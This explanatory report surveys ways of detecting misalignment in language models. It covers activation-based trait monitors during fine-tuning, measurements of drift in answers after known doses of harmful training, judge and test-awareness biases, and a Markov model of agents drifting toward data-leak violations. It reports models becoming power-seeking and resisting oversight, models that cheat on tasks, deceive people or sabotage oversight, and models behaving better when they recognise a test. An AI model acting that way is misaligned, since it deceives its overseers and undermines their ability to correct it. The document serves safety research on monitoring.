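The persona vector, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a simpler way to read a trait from activations. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method requires only a written description of the trait. It subtracts the average activations associated with the trait's opposite from the average activations associated with the trait. The difference is a direction, and a developer can measure how far a model moves along it.

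Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, turned this into an alarm for training runs. Their monitor works in five steps:

1. For each of seven traits (honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, flattery and confidence), they write five system prompts that call for the trait and five that call for its opposite. They combine each prompt with 30 questions, which gives 150 activations on each side.
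2. They subtract one side's average from the other's and scale the difference to a length of 1. The model has not yet had any harmful training, and the seven directions stay fixed from then on.
3. Every ten training steps (a step is one update of the weights), they save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. They run 115 ordinary prompts through it, such as "What's your favorite type of music and why?", and average the activations just before it starts to answer.
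4. They measure how far this average has moved along each direction since the start, and divide by the size of the original average so that different models are comparable.
5. A random forest, fitted to earlier runs in which they had also graded the answers, converts the seven numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. A prediction above 6% raises the alarm.

If $\bar{\mathbf h}^{(k)}$ is the average activation at checkpoint $k$ and $\mathbf d_t$ is the direction for trait $t$, the movement in step 4, before the division, is

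$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \left(\bar{\mathbf h}^{(k)} - \bar{\mathbf h}^{(0)}\right)\cdot \mathbf d_t$$

Real activations in these models contain about 4,000 numbers. An invented model with only two shows the arithmetic. Suppose prompts that call for harmlessness give an average of (4.6, 3.8) and their opposites give (4.0, 3.0). The difference is (0.6, 0.8), which already has a length of 1. Suppose the direction for power-seeking is (0.8, −0.6), and training moves the average on ordinary prompts from (4.0, 3.0) to (3.5, 2.0):

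| | Harmlessness | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.6 × 4.0 + 0.8 × 3.0 = 4.8 | 0.8 × 4.0 − 0.6 × 3.0 = 1.4 |
| At the checkpoint | 0.6 × 3.5 + 0.8 × 2.0 = 3.7 | 0.8 × 3.5 − 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.6 |
| Change | −1.1 | +0.2 |
| Divided by the original length, 5 | −0.22 | +0.04 |

The model has moved far from harmlessness and slightly towards power-seeking. The random forest, trained on earlier runs, estimates how many misaligned answers usually go with such a shift.

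### How many steps of warning

Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the monitor on four kinds of training data and tested it on three others: number sequences with sinister associations, risky financial advice, and subtle misinformation about medicine, law and security. They fine-tuned four open models three times on each of the three test datasets, which gave 36 runs and 468 checkpoints. At 217 of these checkpoints, more than 6% of the model's answers were misaligned. The monitor missed four of the 217 (1.8%) and raised five false alarms at the other 251 (2.0%).

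The model became dangerous in 24 of the runs. The alarm came before the checkpoint at which the answers crossed 6% in only four of these runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. The average warning was 0.4 training steps and the median was zero.

The few early and late alarms were grouped by model and dataset. The alarm came one checkpoint early in all three LLaMA runs on financial advice and one checkpoint late in all three Gemma runs on misinformation. A developer could not count on the same timing with a new model or new data.

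The experiment could not detect a warning shorter than ten steps. If the activations shifted at step 31 and the answers at step 39, both changes would first appear at step 40. The test of answers is also coarse. The model answers 72 questions once each, so if all the answers are usable, four misaligned ones count as safe (5.6%) and five as dangerous (6.9%). A chance difference in one answer can move the recorded crossing by a whole checkpoint. More frequent checks with more questions might show whether there is a short warning interval.

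Unlike an engineer, a developer can often work with a typical warning interval of zero, because nobody is using the model yet. When the alarm sounds, the developer can stop the run, test the model's answers properly and go back to an earlier checkpoint. Frequent checks are practical because the monitor doesn't need the model to write answers or a second model to grade them.

Reverting to a checkpoint from before misalignment appeared may sacrifice little of what the model has learned, depending on the task. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs on insecure code, the last safe checkpoint had on average already learned 93% of the task. In their runs on medical advice, misalignment appeared when the models had learned only about 39% of the task, so stopping in time meant giving up most of the intended learning.

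### Equal drift, unequal danger

A single number would be easier to track than seven. Nghiem and colleagues looked for the weighted sum of the seven changes that best captured the differences between their calibration runs. The sum they found explained 78.6% of the variation, and it mostly measures how much less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking a model has become.

Two LLaMA fine-tuning runs moved equally far along this line, but the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, and the one trained on subtle misinformation did so 29.2% of the time. A sum of trait changes can hide such a difference because different changes can add up to the same total. With equal weights, a model that loses 0.4 in helpfulness and 0.1 in harmlessness gets the same total as one that loses 0.1 in helpfulness and 0.4 in harmlessness, though the second is probably much more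 dangerous.

The same problem appeared across the test runs:

| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| The weighted sum | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total distance the activations moved | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Training loss (how badly the model predicts its training examples) | 47.0% | 15.9% |

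The choice of directions matters more than their number. Using only the directions for honesty and willingness to accept correction missed no more dangerous checkpoints than using all seven traits. Using seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints.

Harmless training can also cause large drift inside a model. Nghiem and colleagues trained one version of each of four models on reckless stories about extreme sports, and another on safety-conscious stories written for the same prompts. In LLaMA, the safe stories caused 72% as much drift as the reckless ones. Yet across the four models, the versions trained on safe stories gave misaligned answers at most 0.5% of the time, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% for those trained on reckless stories.

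This was a harder test of false alarms than the main one, where all the runs that stayed safe used the number sequences and barely drifted. The monitor still raised false alarms at only 0.9% of safe checkpoints. It missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints, and the ones it missed were all close to the threshold. In much longer runs on ordinary instructions, an alarm based on the weighted sum alone raised false alarms at about 69% of checkpoints. Accounting for the number of training steps removed nearly all of them.

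### Gradual decline or sudden break

The length of any warning interval depends on how misalignment develops during training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that it develops gradually. In most of the paper's runs, misalignment rose along a smooth logarithmic curve as the training loss fell. But the loss was a poor warning sign in Nghiem and colleagues' tests, probably because the same loss can correspond to different amounts of misalignment, depending on the training data.

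Schreiber and Goldstein found a more abrupt pattern. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed almost no misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code up to step 8 of 40, then got sharply worse. Across the affected runs, the last safe checkpoint came anywhere from step 8 to step 36. In two Qwen3-235B runs that differed only in random seed, it came at step 24 and step 12. The number of steps completed is therefore a poor guide to when a model will fail.

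*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reviews a report of even faster change, in which models lost many of their refusals within five training steps on harmless data. A monitor that checks every ten steps would be too slow to catch this.

Part of the disagreement may come from the way researchers count. Nghiem and colleagues have a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 and count it as misaligned below 30. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the average falls by 10 points at every checkpoint:

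| Checkpoint | Average score | Answers below 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 0.003% |
| 2 | 60 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 50 | 2% |
| 4 | 40 | 16% |
| 5 | 30 | 50% |

The average falls steadily, but the misalignment rate stays near zero and then rises sharply. A developer who plotted the average would see trouble by checkpoint 2, two checkpoints before the rate passed 6%, without looking inside the model. This works only if most answers get worse together, because the average gives little warning when a few become terrible and the rest stay good. Real models may be closer to the latter case, since Zhang and colleagues found that harmlessness scores could range from 73 on some questions to 99 on others.

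Harmful behaviour may also spread late because of how it generalises. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often models show a trained trait on the subject of their training and on other subjects. When training updates the whole model, the two rates often lie on a straight line once each is converted to a position on a bell curve. For example, if the rate on other subjects lags by two standard deviations, a model that misbehaves on 50% of questions within the training subject does so on only 2% of questions elsewhere. When the rate within the subject reaches 84%, the rate elsewhere is 16%, and at 98% it is 50%. A developer who knew the line could use the rate within the subject as an early indicator of misbehaviour elsewhere, but the line's slope depends on which layers the training changes.

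A sudden change inside the model would be useful for detecting drift if it reliably came with or before the change in behaviour. In 2025 Edward Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition in which the weights being trained abruptly changed direction. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce it by training a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They found a jump around step 200 of the first phase but none in the later phases, and the internal signs did not consistently match the rate of misaligned answers.

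Rao and colleagues also found that differences in answer length can make results about recovery misleading. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to cure the model and protect it from the second round of risky advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the protection disappeared.

The speed of drift also depends on how much of the model the training can change. When Nghiem and colleagues trained only the small set of weights that LoRA adds, drift built up over about 60 steps. When they trained all the weights, it had reached its full extent by step 10, their first check. *RefusalGuard* (2026) trained a LLaMA model on just ten harmful examples and found that the internal activity linked to refusals weakened steadily while more attacks succeeded. A steady internal decline therefore doesn't guarantee an early warning,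 because the behaviour may worsen at the same time.

### When the monitor needs recalibrating

The main tests used models with 7 to 9 billion weights, which are small by current standards. Without recalibration, Nghiem and colleagues' random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. After recalibration with runs from that model, it missed 16.4%. A second 14-billion-weight model, Phi-4, needed no recalibration. When fine-tuning updated all of a model's weights, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints because it consistently underestimated misalignment.

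Recalibration didn't help when the model was already misaligned at the start. The original monitor never raised an alarm for such models, and a recalibrated one either missed many dangerous checkpoints or raised many false alarms. Drift measured from a misaligned baseline shows only how far the model has moved from that baseline.

Calibration also requires examples of failure. When Nghiem and colleagues left out all harmful advice and the extreme sports stories, the monitor had almost no dangerous checkpoints to learn from for three of the four models, and it missed every one in those models' tests. Examples of failure are scarce for physical machines too, but an AI developer can create them by deliberately ruining copies of a model.

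Models made harmful on purpose may not resemble the accidents that developers want to catch. The harmful test runs used data full of harmful advice, whereas a company is more likely to have a few bad examples among many good ones, or to use a faulty reward in training. Nghiem and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning or backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears.

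The monitor needs access to the model's activations, and it covers training rather than everyday use. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) suggests measuring movement along a similar direction in deployed models in real time, but leaves this to future work.

### How close this is to a known failure mode

A bearing engineer knows which part will crack, what the crack will sound like and that it will not heal. For emergent misalignment, researchers partly know which part of the model will change and what signal the change will give. Different kinds of bad data seem to push models the same way. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) trained models separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, then tested them on ten pairs of good and bad answers written by the medical model. All three had become more inclined towards the bad answer in nine of the ten pairs. Researchers can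 also change the behaviour by turning the toxic persona feature up or down, so the combined evidence goes well beyond correlation.

But the failure can probably arise in more than one way. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes training that suppresses the internal features linked to misalignment. This worked for one pass through the data, but the misalignment came back with further training. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* finds that other features weaken as the toxic ones grow, and that restoring some of them can realign a model. A developer who monitored only the toxic persona could miss a model that had mainly lost its helpful persona. The most informative traits in Nghiem and colleagues' monitor also differed from model to model.

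The damage can also be reversed. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign the GPT-4o model that Wang and colleagues had trained on insecure code. A forecast of remaining useful life that assumed the decline was permanent would be wrong as soon as the mix of training data improved.

Nghiem and colleagues' monitor estimates the current rate of misaligned answers, not the number of steps left before the rate reaches 6%. Its readings would be hard to extrapolate with checks this far apart. In the runs that became dangerous, about nine of the 13 checkpoints were already above the threshold, leaving around four from which to estimate a trend. A developer could take readings more often, but in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments a change of random seed was enough to halve the time to failure.

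## Measuring drift in answers after known doses of harmful training

Most people who test a deployed model cannot read its activations, so their health indicator has to come from its answers. Unlike vibration sensors, tests of AI behaviour seldom come with a figure for the smallest change they can detect. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026), Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University worked out such a figure by giving models known amounts of harmful training and measuring how much of the effect showed in their answers.

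### A known dose

Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which answers directly. Every training set contained the same 6,000 medical questions, each with either a correct answer or a subtly harmful one. The share of harmful answers, or dose, ranged from 0% to 100%, and each larger dose included all the harmful answers from the smaller ones.

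The baseline was the model trained on correct advice alone, because fine-tuning can change behaviour whatever the content. Training on correct medical advice lowered the share of harmful requests refused by 19 percentage points for Llama and by 31 points for Qwen with its reasoning switched off, compared with the original models. Using the original models as the baseline would have wrongly attributed those drops to the harmful advice.

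The two main sets of test questions had 30 questions each. The first, on self-interest, tested whether the model would turn down resources, access or autonomy that its task did not require. The second tested whether it would let its operator stop or modify it. Each question was written in six wordings, making 180 prompts per set. A third set had 35 clearly harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, in one wording each.

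Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, sorted the replies into categories such as seeking the extra resource, declining it or hedging. Only declining counted as aligned. The health indicator is the share of aligned answers, and drift here is how many percentage points that share falls below the baseline model's.

### Comparing a model with itself

Every model answered each prompt twice. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers from the same model to the same prompt, and $J$ is the score that a judge gives, then

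$$E[J(y_1)] - E[J(y_2)] = 0$$

for any judge, however biased, because a judge that is too strict is too strict with both. This is a null test, a measurement whose true value is known to be zero, and whatever it reads is noise. In 40 such comparisons on self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40, as many as chance would produce.

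Kaplan (2026) developed the method a month earlier, in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, for models compressed to run more cheaply. That study also had a second null test, which generated the model's answers with different software that in theory leaves their distribution unchanged. The test exposed two programming errors that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality. Operators moving a model to new machines could similarly run the unchanged model on both the old and the new ones. In the drift study, the original Qwen's scores differed by up to 3 points between rented servers.

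Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness. When the judge scored 600 replies again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The judge accounted for 2 to 16% of the variability in comparisons of self-interest. If the judge's share is 10%, a perfect judge would narrow the margin of error by about 5%, about as much as adding three or four questions to the original 30.

Rewording existing questions helps less than adding new ones, because a model tends to answer all versions of a question similarly. In the noisiest comparison, this tripled the variance, so 180 answers gave about as much information as 60 independent ones.

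### The smallest drift the test can detect

The minimum detectable drift is the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, while raising a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed:

$$\text{minimum detectable drift} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SE = 2.8 \times SE$$

$SE$ is the standard error of the difference between the two models. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. Raising that chance to 90% would replace 0.84 with 1.28 and make the smallest detectable drift 16% larger. Kaplan reports these values, in percentage points, for comparisons that showed little or no drift:

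| Model | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11–15 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 22–23 |
| Llama | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 20–21 |

The test is most precise for Qwen with reasoning on because that model gives the aligned answer on self-interest about 95% of the time, which leaves little room for random variation. Llama gives it about 63% of the time. The readings are coarsest for the harmful requests because there are only 35 prompts.

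The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a change one-third the size takes nine times as many questions. Detecting a drift of 1 point instead of 3 would take 270 questions instead of 30, which is 1,620 prompts with six wordings each. Detecting a 5-point change in the response to harmful requests, instead of a 15-point change, would take 315 requests instead of 35.

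Many published misalignment rates are below 1%, where small differences are harder still to measure. Distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. A common test for emergent misalignment uses only eight questions, and repeating them thousands of times does not produce thousands of independent answers.

When a comparison finds no significant change, the study reports how large a drift could have gone unnoticed. This bound is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% confidence interval. For Qwen at a dose of 75% with reasoning on, the aligned share changed by −1.2 points, with an interval from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound is 2.9 points. For Qwen at 25% with reasoning off, the change was also not significant, but the interval ran from −9.2 to +0.3, so the aligned share could have fallen by about 9 points. The second result should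 therefore reassure a safety team less than the first.

### Flat with reasoning on, steep with it off

The same fine-tuned copies of Qwen gave very different results depending on whether they reasoned first:

| Harmful share of training | Self-interest drift, reasoning on | Self-interest drift, reasoning off | Harmful medical advice, reasoning on | Harmful medical advice, reasoning off | Internal reading |
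|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | 0% | 25% | 49% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 2% | 42% | 71% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 4% | 51% | 94% |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 7% | 54% | 100% |

With reasoning on, the test detected no drift in Qwen on self-interest at any dose up to 75%. A second copy trained at 75% from a different random starting point gave a similar result. With reasoning off, the same weights drifted further at every dose. Llama, which has no reasoning phase, behaved more like Qwen with reasoning off, losing 19 points at 75% and 31 at 100%.

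The last column shows how far the activations moved along the power-seeking direction used in Nghiem and colleagues' monitor, as a share of the movement at 100%. This movement rose steadily with the dose, but it would have been a poor alarm on its own. Training on correct advice produced about twice as much movement as the harmful content then added, without making the model's answers on self-interest any less aligned. The measure indicated harm only when compared with a model that had received the same amount of harmless training.

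A second judge, which graded replies from 1 to 7, also found no drift at 75% with reasoning on. Since 97% of the baseline model's replies already scored 7, the finer scale added almost no information.

### How much reasoning it takes

To find out how much reasoning the model needed to keep drift out of its answers, Kaplan cut the reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens and had the model answer at once. At a dose of 75%, self-interest drift fell from 21 points with no reasoning to 5 points after 256 tokens, roughly 200 words. In 87% of the 256-token runs, the model had not finished reasoning when it reached the limit. Longer reasoning made little difference.

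The next experiment replaced the model's reasoning with meaningless filler. The first filler was a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, but the model then answered most questions by talking about the trip. The second attempt used rows of dots or one repeated sentence. Drift at 75% was 23 points with nothing before the answer, 15 with either of these fillers and 5 with the model's own reasoning. Filler seems to reduce drift a little under half as much as reasoning does, but this is uncertain because filler differed significantly from no reasoning in only one of four comparisons.

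One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning gives the developer's original safety training more influence over the answer. A third is a ceiling effect, since reasoning makes even the baseline model more aligned and so leaves less room for differences to show.

A rough calculation suggests that the ceiling accounts for about half of the masking, and the rest needs another explanation. The calculation assumes that reasoning moves every version of Qwen the same distance along a bell curve. Turning reasoning on cut the baseline model's non-aligned answers from 12.2% to 3.4%, a move of 0.66 standard deviations. The same move would take the copy trained at 75% from 42.6% to about 20%. Its drift from the baseline would then fall from 30 points to 16, but the measured drift with reasoning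 on was 1.2 points.

The model did not seem to reason its way to a selfish plan and then give an innocent answer. At 75%, only 6 of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. At 100%, the opposite was more common: in 22 of 335 replies, aligned reasoning came before a misaligned answer. These counts are approximate because the study judged the reasoning with a classifier that had been validated only on answers.

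With reasoning on, unfinished answers did become more common after fine-tuning, and counting them required no judge. The original Qwen almost never used up its 8,000-token limit before answering, but the copy trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of the prompts, and the fully harmful copy on 40%. Counting unfinished answers is an easy way to notice that somebody has fine-tuned a reasoning model, but it helps little in judging whether the change is harmful.

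### An average that missed the shift

A preliminary run covered seven traits with 47 questions. The fully harmful copy of Qwen scored only 2.6 points below the baseline on all seven combined, well within the noise. But its score for self-interest fell by about 18 points and its score for acceptance of oversight by about 16.

Averaging all seven traits diluted the falls of 18 and 16 points in two of them. If the other five had stayed the same and all seven counted equally, the average would have fallen by (18 + 16) / 7, or about 5 points. The interval around the overall result implies that the run could reliably detect only falls of about 7.6 points or more.

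Splitting the score by trait solves this, but a trait may stand out by chance, as with the creature words. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions for the two traits that had moved. On the new questions, self-interest fell by 12 points instead of 18, and with reasoning on, the drop in acceptance of oversight was too small to be reliable.

### A steady indicator over a moving tendency

A company that tracked Qwen's answers only with reasoning on would have seen a flat indicator up to a dose of 75%, then a jump of more than 7 points by 90%. No trend line through the earlier readings would have predicted this jump. With reasoning off, drift was already clear at 50%. The warning interval, measured in dose rather than time, is therefore at least 25 percentage points, since the jump came somewhere after 75%. The estimate of where it came is based on only one run each at 90%, 95% and 99%.

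Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a similar pattern without changing the reasoning setting. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation, then asked questions unrelated to code. At every mixture up to 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. They then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a piece of Python code:

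| Insecure code in training | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The coding prompt's resemblance to the harmful training examples was enough to bring out the behaviour. Wang and colleagues' misaligned GPT-4o passed its tests again after training on a little secure code. But after Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned model on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, it could still give misaligned answers to prompts with coding cues. A team that tested it only with standard questions would have concluded that it had fully recovered.

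Even with a well-chosen prompt, measured misalignment may not rise steadily with the dose of harmful training. On some questions, it peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell as the share rose further, and repeated training runs confirmed that this was not noise. A monitor that relies on one or two questions could therefore record an improvement while the overall rate of misalignment was getting worse.

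In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, a model trained to cheat on coding problems scored 0% on their main misalignment test, although its toxic persona feature had become more active. On other tests, it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often.

### Whether the hidden change matters

A change that never reaches a model's answers harms nobody. If a clinic always ran the 75% copy of Qwen with reasoning on, about 2% of the model's medical advice would be harmful by the study's count. The figure with reasoning off would not apply, because the clinic never runs the model that way. An operator who withdrew every model with a worse hidden score would also lose many that might never cause trouble.

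Reasoning is a setting in the harness, and operators often reduce it to save time and money, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. If the clinic switched Qwen's reasoning off, harmful advice would jump from 2% to 42% with no new training, and a safety check that runs only when the weights change would miss it. The copy trained on 75% harmful data is also much closer to the visible jump than the copy trained on 25%, though both look safe with reasoning on.

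The score under the live settings is the better estimate of current harm, and it should determine whether the product stays in service. The score with reasoning off indicates how much the model's safety depends on those settings, so a large gap between the two scores is a reason to forbid changing the settings without a new test. Kaplan recommends testing both ways. Both of the study's models have fewer than 10 billion weights, so it is unknown whether reasoning masks drift as strongly in large commercial models.

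### When a judge's mistakes cancel

An AI judge may be less capable than the model it grades. Kaplan argues that this hardly matters for drift, because a judge that makes the same mistakes before and after a change will have them cancel in the comparison. The algebra shows how far this holds. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's answers are harmful, and the judge flags a share $a$ of the harmful answers and a share $b$ of the harmless ones. The recorded rate is $q = b + (a - b)p$, and if $a$ and $b$ stay the same,

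$$q_{\text{new}} - q_{\text{old}} = (a - b)(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}})$$

The standalone false-alarm term $b$ cancels, but the measured drift is still the true drift multiplied by $a - b$, so it comes out too small. When tested on answers already known to be harmful or correct, the medical-advice classifier flagged 77% of the harmful ones and none of the correct ones. At those rates, the recorded gap of 40 points between reasoning on and off would correspond to a true gap of about 52 points.

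Larger errors arise when $a$ or $b$ differs between versions. Suppose 10% of answers are harmful before and after an update, but the new version's style raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 2% to 5%. The recorded rate of harmful answers rises by 0.03 × 90%, or 2.7 points, although the true rate has not changed. This false increase is about as large as the smallest drift Kaplan's test can detect at its best.

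The null test cannot detect this problem because both of its samples come from the same version. It reads zero even if the judge's errors would change completely with the next version. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two models is more fragile than rating one, because a correction for the judge's errors may work better for one model than the other.

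Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, checked how often this happens. Three AI judges assessed code by 35 programming agents on 250 tasks. Automatic tests had already established whether the code worked. All three judges made errors that depended on which agent had written the code, even for the same task and the same test result. They were more likely to accept failed code from more capable agents, which would make upgrades look better than they are. Correcting a new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

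A scorer with good overall accuracy can also misjudge the difference between two conditions. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied whether different follow-up prompts made models more likely to invent facts about things that do not exist. The automatic scorer had an overall F1 score (a common combined measure of accuracy) of 0.916. But measured against another AI model used as the reference, it wrongly flagged 2.6% of sound answers under one type of prompt and 33.3% under another. For one pair of prompts, it recorded a difference of 9.3 points, while the reference model found 2.3.

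Errors of this size could not have caused Qwen's 30-point drop, which the second judge also found, but they do call for caution with small drifts. With reasoning off, for example, training on correct advice seemed to make Qwen 5 points more aligned than the original model. The classifier had forced every reply into a category, even those that had misunderstood the question. Once Kaplan set those replies aside, the gain halved and was no longer significant. People can catch such errors by labelling a sample of answers from both versions after each update.

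### Questions that look like tests

Like a judge's bias, a model's ability to recognise tests largely drops out of a before-and-after comparison if it stays constant, but this ability has been growing. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell test transcripts from real conversations. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 (guessing gives 0.5), and the newest model in each commercial family did best. The paper also cites Anthropic's finding that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had almost no such awareness until recently but came close to American ones within a few months.

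Recognising a test matters only if it changes what a model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) told 35 open models that a grader would assess their response to a harmful request. Average compliance fell from 18.0% to 13.2%. But telling the models that the situation was real lowered it slightly more, to 12.2%, so part of the effect may come from adding any warning. Knecht and colleagues, cited by Kaplan, found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested.

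The newest models may react more strongly to being told that a task is part of a benchmark. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single task.

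Such a model could appear to improve without behaving any better in real use. Suppose it cheats on 34% of the tasks it classifies as real and 7% of those it classifies as tests. If an update raises the share of test tasks that it classifies as tests from 20% to 80% and changes nothing else, the measured cheating rate falls from 28.6% to 12.4%. A drift detector would correctly flag the change, but the safety team would probably mistake it for an improvement in behaviour.

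Kaplan checked for this problem in two ways. First, two AI judges rated how much the questions resembled a test. The average rating was 6 out of 7, but across the 30 questions on self-interest, answers to the more test-like questions drifted no less than answers to the others. Second, Kaplan counted how often Qwen's reasoning mentioned being tested. This happened on 11 to 15% of prompts for the original model and all the copies fine-tuned on medical advice, so the harmful copies did not mention it noticeably more often than the original.

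The second check is weak, because few mentions of being tested do not show that a model has failed to notice the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what six open models wrote with a signal in their activations that separates tests from ordinary use. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the correlation between the signal and the written answers never exceeded 0.19. In the opposite case, an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

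Anthropic now looks for evaluation awareness inside its models. It found that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally represented the situation as a test and this influenced a choice, up from 36% or less for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company does not report how much the choices changed or in which direction. Without those figures, nobody can correct a comparison between Mythos 5.2 and the earlier models for the difference in awareness.

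Drift did not vary with how much the questions looked like a test. This is reasonable evidence that the model's awareness of being tested did not distort the results for the accidental kind of drift that Kaplan induced, but it does not cover a model that deliberately behaves well on tests. For that case, Kaplan suggests drawing test questions unpredictably from real use and also reading the model's activations, but did not try either method on a model that was hiding its drift.

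## Forecasting failure within one conversation or one agent task

In Kaplan's study, training on harmful answers made the models drift. A conversation or agent task can also go wrong while the model's weights stay fixed, because each step adds to what the model reads before the next one. These failures develop over steps rather than months, and they end with the run, unlike changes that an agent carries from one task to the next. A company with only a handful of model versions may have records of thousands of finished runs, many of which failed. Forecasting an AI system's remaining useful life should therefore be easiest within a single run, if it is possible at all.

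### Risk levels as a Markov chain

Suppose a company asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent looks up customer records, reads emails that contain personal details, saves them to a working file and emails the file to an outside address. Each step looks reasonable, but together they leak data. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tried to estimate after every step how close an agent is to such a violation.

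They describe the agent's position by the most sensitive data it has read (five grades, from none to credentials), the most powerful tool it has used (four grades, from reading files to network access) and how easily someone could undo its actions (three grades). Twelve rules sort the 60 combinations into five risk levels. An agent that has read credentials is at "elevated", for example, and one that has both read sensitive data and used the network is at "critical". If its action is also irreversible, the level is "violated".

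Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks, several times each, which gave 357 traces (step-by-step records) with an average length of 8.3 steps. From 285 of these they counted how often an agent at one level moved to each of the others in the next step:

| From | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
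| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |

This table defines a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. "Violated" is an absorbing state, meaning the chain never leaves it.

The critical level is the simplest to work out, because the agent either stays there or commits a violation, with a 7% chance of a violation at each step. The chance of a violation within five steps is $1 - 0.93^5$, or about 30%, and the mean wait is 1/0.07, or about 14 steps.

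The other levels require a little matrix algebra, because an agent can pass through several of them on the way. Let $Q$ hold the probabilities of moving among the four levels short of a violation. $Q^2$ then gives the probabilities after two steps, $Q^3$ after three, and so on. Adding them all up gives the fundamental matrix,

$$N = I + Q + Q^2 + \dots = (I - Q)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each entry of $N$ is the average number of steps that an agent starting at one level will spend at another before the violation. An agent that starts at mild will spend 3.85 steps there, 2.63 at elevated and 4.51 at critical. The total, 11 steps, is its remaining useful life.

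| Level now | Violation within five steps | Mean steps to violation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 27% | 14.2 |
| Mild | 45% | 11.0 |
| Elevated | 30% | 14.3 |
| Critical | 30% | 14.3 |

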